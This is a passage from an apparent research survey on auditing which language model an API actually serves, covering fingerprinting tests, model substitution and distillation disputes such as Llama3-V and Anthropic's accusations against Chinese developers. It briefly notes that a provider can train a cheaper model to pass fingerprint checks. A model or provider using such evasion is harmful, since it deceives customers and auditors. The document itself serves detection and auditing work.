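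where *m* is the number of references, *r* is how many of them score lower than the relay's reply, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. For an honest relay, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method then adds up −2 ln *u* over the turns. With four turns and a 5% significance level, the auditor flags the relay if the sum exceeds 15.5.

This example uses *V* = 0.5 throughout. If the relay's reply ranks last on three turns and second to last on the fourth, the values of *u* are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the sum is 16.2, so the auditor flags the relay. If it ranks last twice and second to last twice, the sum is 14.0, which is too low to flag the relay.

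With four references, one turn usually isn't enough to detect a substitute. If a substitute always ranks last, its *u* lies between 0 and 0.2 and falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time.

Tian tested LINEUP on Sonnet and Sol, with three substitutes for each. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 conversations with the claimed model and correctly flagged 81% of 240 conversations with a substitute. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% for each of Sol's other two substitutes. Checking four turns took 16 reference calls, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

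At these rates, about 62% of the auditor's flags are correct if one conversation in ten involves a substitute model, and 13% if one in a hundred does. A stricter threshold would help an auditor who screens many relays. In experiments that used open models as the claimed model, eight references per turn kept the detection rate between 0.81 and 0.97 at a 1% significance level.

The shared conversation history matters more than the ranking. Tian also ran an MMD test with references from the same conversation, using a neural network to summarize each reply numerically and comparing those summaries instead of comparing the replies position by position. The test detected every substitute, with a false-positive rate of 0.05.

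The 1/20 argument assumes that the relay and the official service use the same settings and that the official model doesn't change between the two calls. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days late, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. The delay may not fully explain these rejections, because that run also used a different reasoning setting. The test compares the relay with the official service, so it can't show whether the model's own developer has switched to a cheaper model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can also train a cheaper model to pass fingerprint checks.

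### What counts as the same model

A service may run the claimed model's weights at lower precision or add a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer usually can't see), and either can change the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that different serving software can also produce different outputs from the same weights and settings. The auditor has to decide which of these changes matter.

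*Token Arena* (2026) grades commercial services by how far their token probabilities are from those of the developer's own service. The three grades are "faithful", "drifted", and "quantised or modified". The benchmark doesn't penalise a provider that openly labels a version as quantised.

A regulator may need a stricter definition of "the same model", since a model that passed a safety review can behave differently under another system prompt. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) therefore try to identify an instance, meaning particular weights together with a system prompt and sampling settings. They ask the model for a random sequence of 500 symbols made up of two given tokens, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at producing random sequences, and their output deviates from randomness in ways that differ between instances. A classifier tries to identify the instance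 from 57 statistics of the sequence, such as how often it switches from one symbol to the other.

In a test on 237 instances of 25 models, FLIPS identified the right instance 77% of the time, using 32 sequences from each. It got the base model wrong only 1% as often as random guessing would. The figure was 5% for the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), 19% for the quantisation and 25% for the system prompt.

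The regulator would also need to notice an instance that nobody has reviewed. When Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of the instances out of the training data, FLIPS recognised 41% of the samples from these as new, so the regulator would mistake most such samples for the output of instances that had already passed. Only 23% of the samples FLIPS called new really were, which implies that it also mislabelled about 15% of the samples from known instances as new.

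The first version of the paper reported 96.2% accuracy from eight sequences. Some statistics are undefined for some sequences, and the code filled these gaps with the instance's average over the training and test data combined, which revealed the correct answer. Without this leak, the original method was right 24.6% of the time. The revised method reaches 60.1% with eight sequences.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition. They count a service as running the claimed model if its answers vary no more than that model's own answers do under ordinary changes of prompt and settings. They ask the claimed model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions to which it repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong. A service fails if it departs from these answers significantly more often than the claimed model does.

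Fang and colleagues compared their method with the MMD test on five models in six setups, which varied the temperature, the role described in the system prompt and the use of retrieved documents. Both methods detected all 60 substitutions, but the MMD test also flagged 29 of 30 honest services, while theirs flagged none. With only 30 honest services tested, the true false-positive rate of their method could still be almost 10%. The MMD test had flagged only one of 16 honest services in a separate test that didn't vary the setup in these ways, so the setups probably caused most of its false alarms. Tian tried a reduced version of Fang and colleagues' method in long conversations, and it flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of sessions with a substitute.

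Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, also try to identify the model despite the system prompt, but without knowing which model to expect. They ask the service questions from its own field, then check which of 27 candidate models responds most similarly, including when the candidates have to continue the service's answers. Across 18 system prompts, their method identified the right model 80.6% of the time.

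The auditor can also make LINEUP stricter or more tolerant by changing the score. Tian found that LINEUP with the neural classifier's score rejected honest services with a new temperature, an added system prompt or 8-bit weights at most 14% of the time. When the score was based on the probability that the claimed model gives to each reply, LINEUP rejected services with a changed temperature in every session. The first score suits a customer who only wants to know which model answers, and the second suits a contract that specifies the exact setup.

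A service may pass an equality test only because the auditor collected too few answers to detect a difference. To show that two models are equivalent, the auditor has to set a limit in advance on how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the actual difference is smaller. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 published claims that a quantised model was as good as the original, and none included such a limit.

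## Disputes over copied and distilled language models

In a real dispute, the accuser often has evidence besides the models' outputs. The suspect's weights may be public, or the accuser may have records of who sent queries to the source model. The Llama3-V case and Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers relied largely on such evidence.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On May 29, 2024, Aksh Garg, Siddharth Sharma and Mustafa Aljadery released Llama3-V, a language model that also reads images. They said it cost less than $500 to train and performed about as well as GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of the same type. According to Caixin Global's *Stanford students apologize after being accused of copying Chinese AI model* (2024), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out on June 2 that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese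 company ModelBest had released in May.

ModelBest had built its model with a laboratory at Tsinghua University. The accusers' evidence from outputs concerned the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts from China's Warring States period. The team had spent months scanning the characters and labelling them by hand and had not published the results, yet Llama3-V could read the characters too. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, said that "even the error examples are the same", according to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. CGTN (2024) reported that Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, also pointed to the shared errors and the unpublished data.

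A likelihood ratio shows why such errors are stronger evidence than similar fluency:

LR = P(observation if the suspect is derived) / P(observation if it is independent).

Multiplying the odds of derivation before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 95% of copies and 90% of independent models write fluently, then fluent writing has a ratio of only 1.06 and hardly changes the odds. Now suppose both models misread the same ten characters. A copy repeats the source's wrong reading of a character 90% of the time, and an independent model does so 20% of the time, because some characters look alike. If all ten wrong readings match, the ratio is (0.9 / 0.2)¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the ten errors as independent.)

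The ratio would be far smaller if the labelled characters had been public, because two independent models could then have learned the same labelling mistakes from the same dataset, as language models do with other public text. Unlike a matching rate, the errors also indicate which model came first, because ModelBest's model couldn't have learned its own team's unpublished labels from Llama3-V.

This evidence doesn't show how Llama3-V acquired the errors. Its developers could have copied MiniCPM's weights, trained a model on MiniCPM's answers or obtained the labelled data. Leaked data would explain shared labelling mistakes, but it wouldn't easily explain why the models also share errors on correctly labelled characters.

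### What the weights and code added

Both models' files were public, so the accusers could inspect them. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V's code was very similar to MiniCPM's, with some variable names changed. The two models also had the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined.

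An account on BestHub describes further experiments in which Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code without modification, and MiniCPM's weights ran on Llama3-V's code once the variable names matched. This is strong evidence of copied code but weaker evidence of copied weights, because a model trained from scratch with the same code would also load. In another experiment, adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. This again compares outputs, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would be a more direct test, since a small, patternless difference would be very hard to explain without copying.

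Garg and Sharma admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. In the apology quoted by the Global Times, the developers regretted "not doing the full diligence to verify" that the work was new. CGTN describes the apology as an admission of plagiarism, but the quoted words are narrower and do not mention the weights. The students said they would take the model down.

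### Anthropic's account records

Anthropic has accused other developers of distillation, which leaves no copied files to find. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic identified the developer |
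|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also cites internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. None of the published evidence comes from comparing the three developers' models with Claude. Anthropic uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" for recognising suspicious patterns in customers' requests.

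Account records show who queried whose model and, unlike similar outputs, can't result from shared training data. But they don't show how the developer used the answers, since it might also query a competitor's model to measure its performance. Anthropic infers the purpose from the requests. Many were near-identical prompts sent in huge numbers, and some were instructions for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful as training material. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

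Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims without the records. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Identifying the customer can also be difficult because the developers allegedly bought access through resellers that mix many customers' requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven developers, adding Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the four already accused, and put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

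The September report says more than the February post about what the developers did with the answers. It says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Such requests could reveal a lot about a developer's training, so this is potentially better evidence of use than the number of exchanges, although it still comes from Anthropic's own logs. The report also illustrates the problem with resellers, because some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

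According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar charges against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). CyberScoop reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 different US models. If that is right, Moonshot's models could resemble several sources, and a fingerprint made for any one source might match them only weakly.

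China's commerce ministry said the US government's distillation charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* notes that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the charges were meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but complains of fraudulent accounts and a lack of permission.

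### When the suspect's service passes on the source's answers

Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says that DeepSeek looked for text showing that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code, then sent some of those requests to Claude Opus. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. The commerce ministry's denial addressed the US government's distillation charges, not this allegation in particular.

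If the allegation is true, a tester who fingerprinted Kimi through Moonshot's API could have received Claude's answers and found a near-perfect match, however Kimi had been trained. Repeating the test on the published weights would prevent this error. A test to identify which model an API serves might miss the forwarding if it used ordinary questions, because DeepSeek allegedly selected requests from coding tools.

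### New models mistaken for Claude and GPT

Although Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues set out to study authorship, their paper *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) provides the kind of output evidence that Anthropic's accusations lack. They collected 2,542 texts by 34 models from 11 developers. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, apart from a few refusals. Five language models then served as detectors. Each read one text at a time and guessed which model had written it, without a list of candidates or web access.

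| Detector | Right developer: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right developer: the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 and M3.1 Flash to OpenAI's GPT. Desai and colleagues consider these mistakes consistent with reports of distillation. They cite Anthropic's accusations, a US advisory's claim that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The Grok result has better support than the others because Musk was admitting to his own company's conduct.

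But an attribution to Claude is poor evidence by itself. Of the texts that Fable 5.2 attributed to Anthropic, 51% were by Claude and about 285 were by other developers' models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrote about half of those 285. Failing to recognise a developer is even weaker evidence. Fable 5.2 recognised only 21% of the texts by Cohere's Command A, and none of the accusations described here involve Cohere.

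A detector may label an unfamiliar model with a familiar name. Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, and its accuracy fell sharply on several developers' models released after about that date.

| Developer | Model released before June 2026 | Model released after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 77% | Kimi K3: 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B: 89% | Qwen3.8 27B: 1% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 67% | V4.1 Flash: 15% |
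| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 100% | Gemini 4 Argon: 100% |

(The percentages are the shares of texts for which Fable 5.2 named the right developer.)

Desai and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at the reasons the detectors gave. The detectors mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits for most of the texts by other developers' open models that they attributed to Claude, which suggests they were guessing. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in whose texts all three detectors noted the same dry wit as in Claude's. Some also noted Claude's spaced dashes or its habit of ending on a quotation.

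A detector might make up such reasons after choosing Claude, but Opus 5.5 and Argon found far fewer of Claude's traits in texts by the older Kimi K2, although they also attributed about 90% of those texts to Claude. The researchers' separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shifts, even after they removed the dense style that recent models share. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 therefore probably do write more like Claude than their predecessors did.

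### Why models may write alike

Distillation is one explanation for the resemblance, but its extent doesn't follow Anthropic's counts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude reported by Anthropic | Later model | Detectors' usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | Qwen3.8 Max | GPT |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | M3 | GPT |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | Kimi K3 | Claude |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | GLM-5.3 | Claude |

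(The periods differ. MiniMax's figure is from the February post and the others are from the September report.)

If Anthropic's records are right, a developer can train a model on many of Claude's answers without the model picking up Claude's writing style. This is plausible, because the alleged campaigns sought reasoning and coding skills, while the study tested stories, news and opinion. Alibaba's and MiniMax's models may also have learned their prose style from GPT. A style test would therefore miss some distilled models. Surrogates trained on labels were hard to detect even in image experiments designed to detect them.

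AI-written text in public training data could also make models write alike. The web now contains a lot of it, so a new model can pick up another model's habits even if its developer never queries that model. This would explain a general drift towards GPT, whose text is probably the most common, but it is a less convincing explanation for Kimi K3. Developers draw on much of the same web, yet Moonshot's and Zhipu's new models moved towards Claude while Alibaba's and MiniMax's moved towards GPT. Fable 5.2 could also still recognise most texts by Kimi K2.6, which was released only three months before K3. The web didn't change that much in three months, although Moonshot may have changed which parts of it to use.

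It is harder to rule out that a developer bought another model's outputs. Anthropic says that resellers record customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and that SenseTime trained on such transcripts. A model trained on them would be derived from Claude even if its developer had never opened an account. Two developers might also hire the same firms to write or rate training examples, which could give their models similar habits without either using the other's outputs. Investigators can't distinguish between these possibilities from the texts alone.

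*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested ATLAS, a detector that learns the writing of GPT, Claude and Gemini, then assigns each new text to the one it fits best. ATLAS correctly identified the teachers of models that the researchers had distilled themselves, two for each teacher. It also assigned most of the texts by Grok 4.7 and four open models to GPT. But ATLAS assigns every text to one of the three, even if the model that wrote it has no connection to any of them. The result therefore shows which of the three a model resembles most, but doesn't establish that GPT taught all five.

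*DistDNA* (2026), which proposes another fingerprint for language models, says that claims of copied weights or shared ancestry need evidence beyond similar answers, such as documents or a comparison of weights. It also says that the accused should be able to contest such claims.

The study by Desai and colleagues would be stronger evidence of distillation if it included recent models known to be independent of Claude and GPT. Models whose developers publish all their training data would be best for this comparison, because anyone could search that data for Claude's or GPT's answers.
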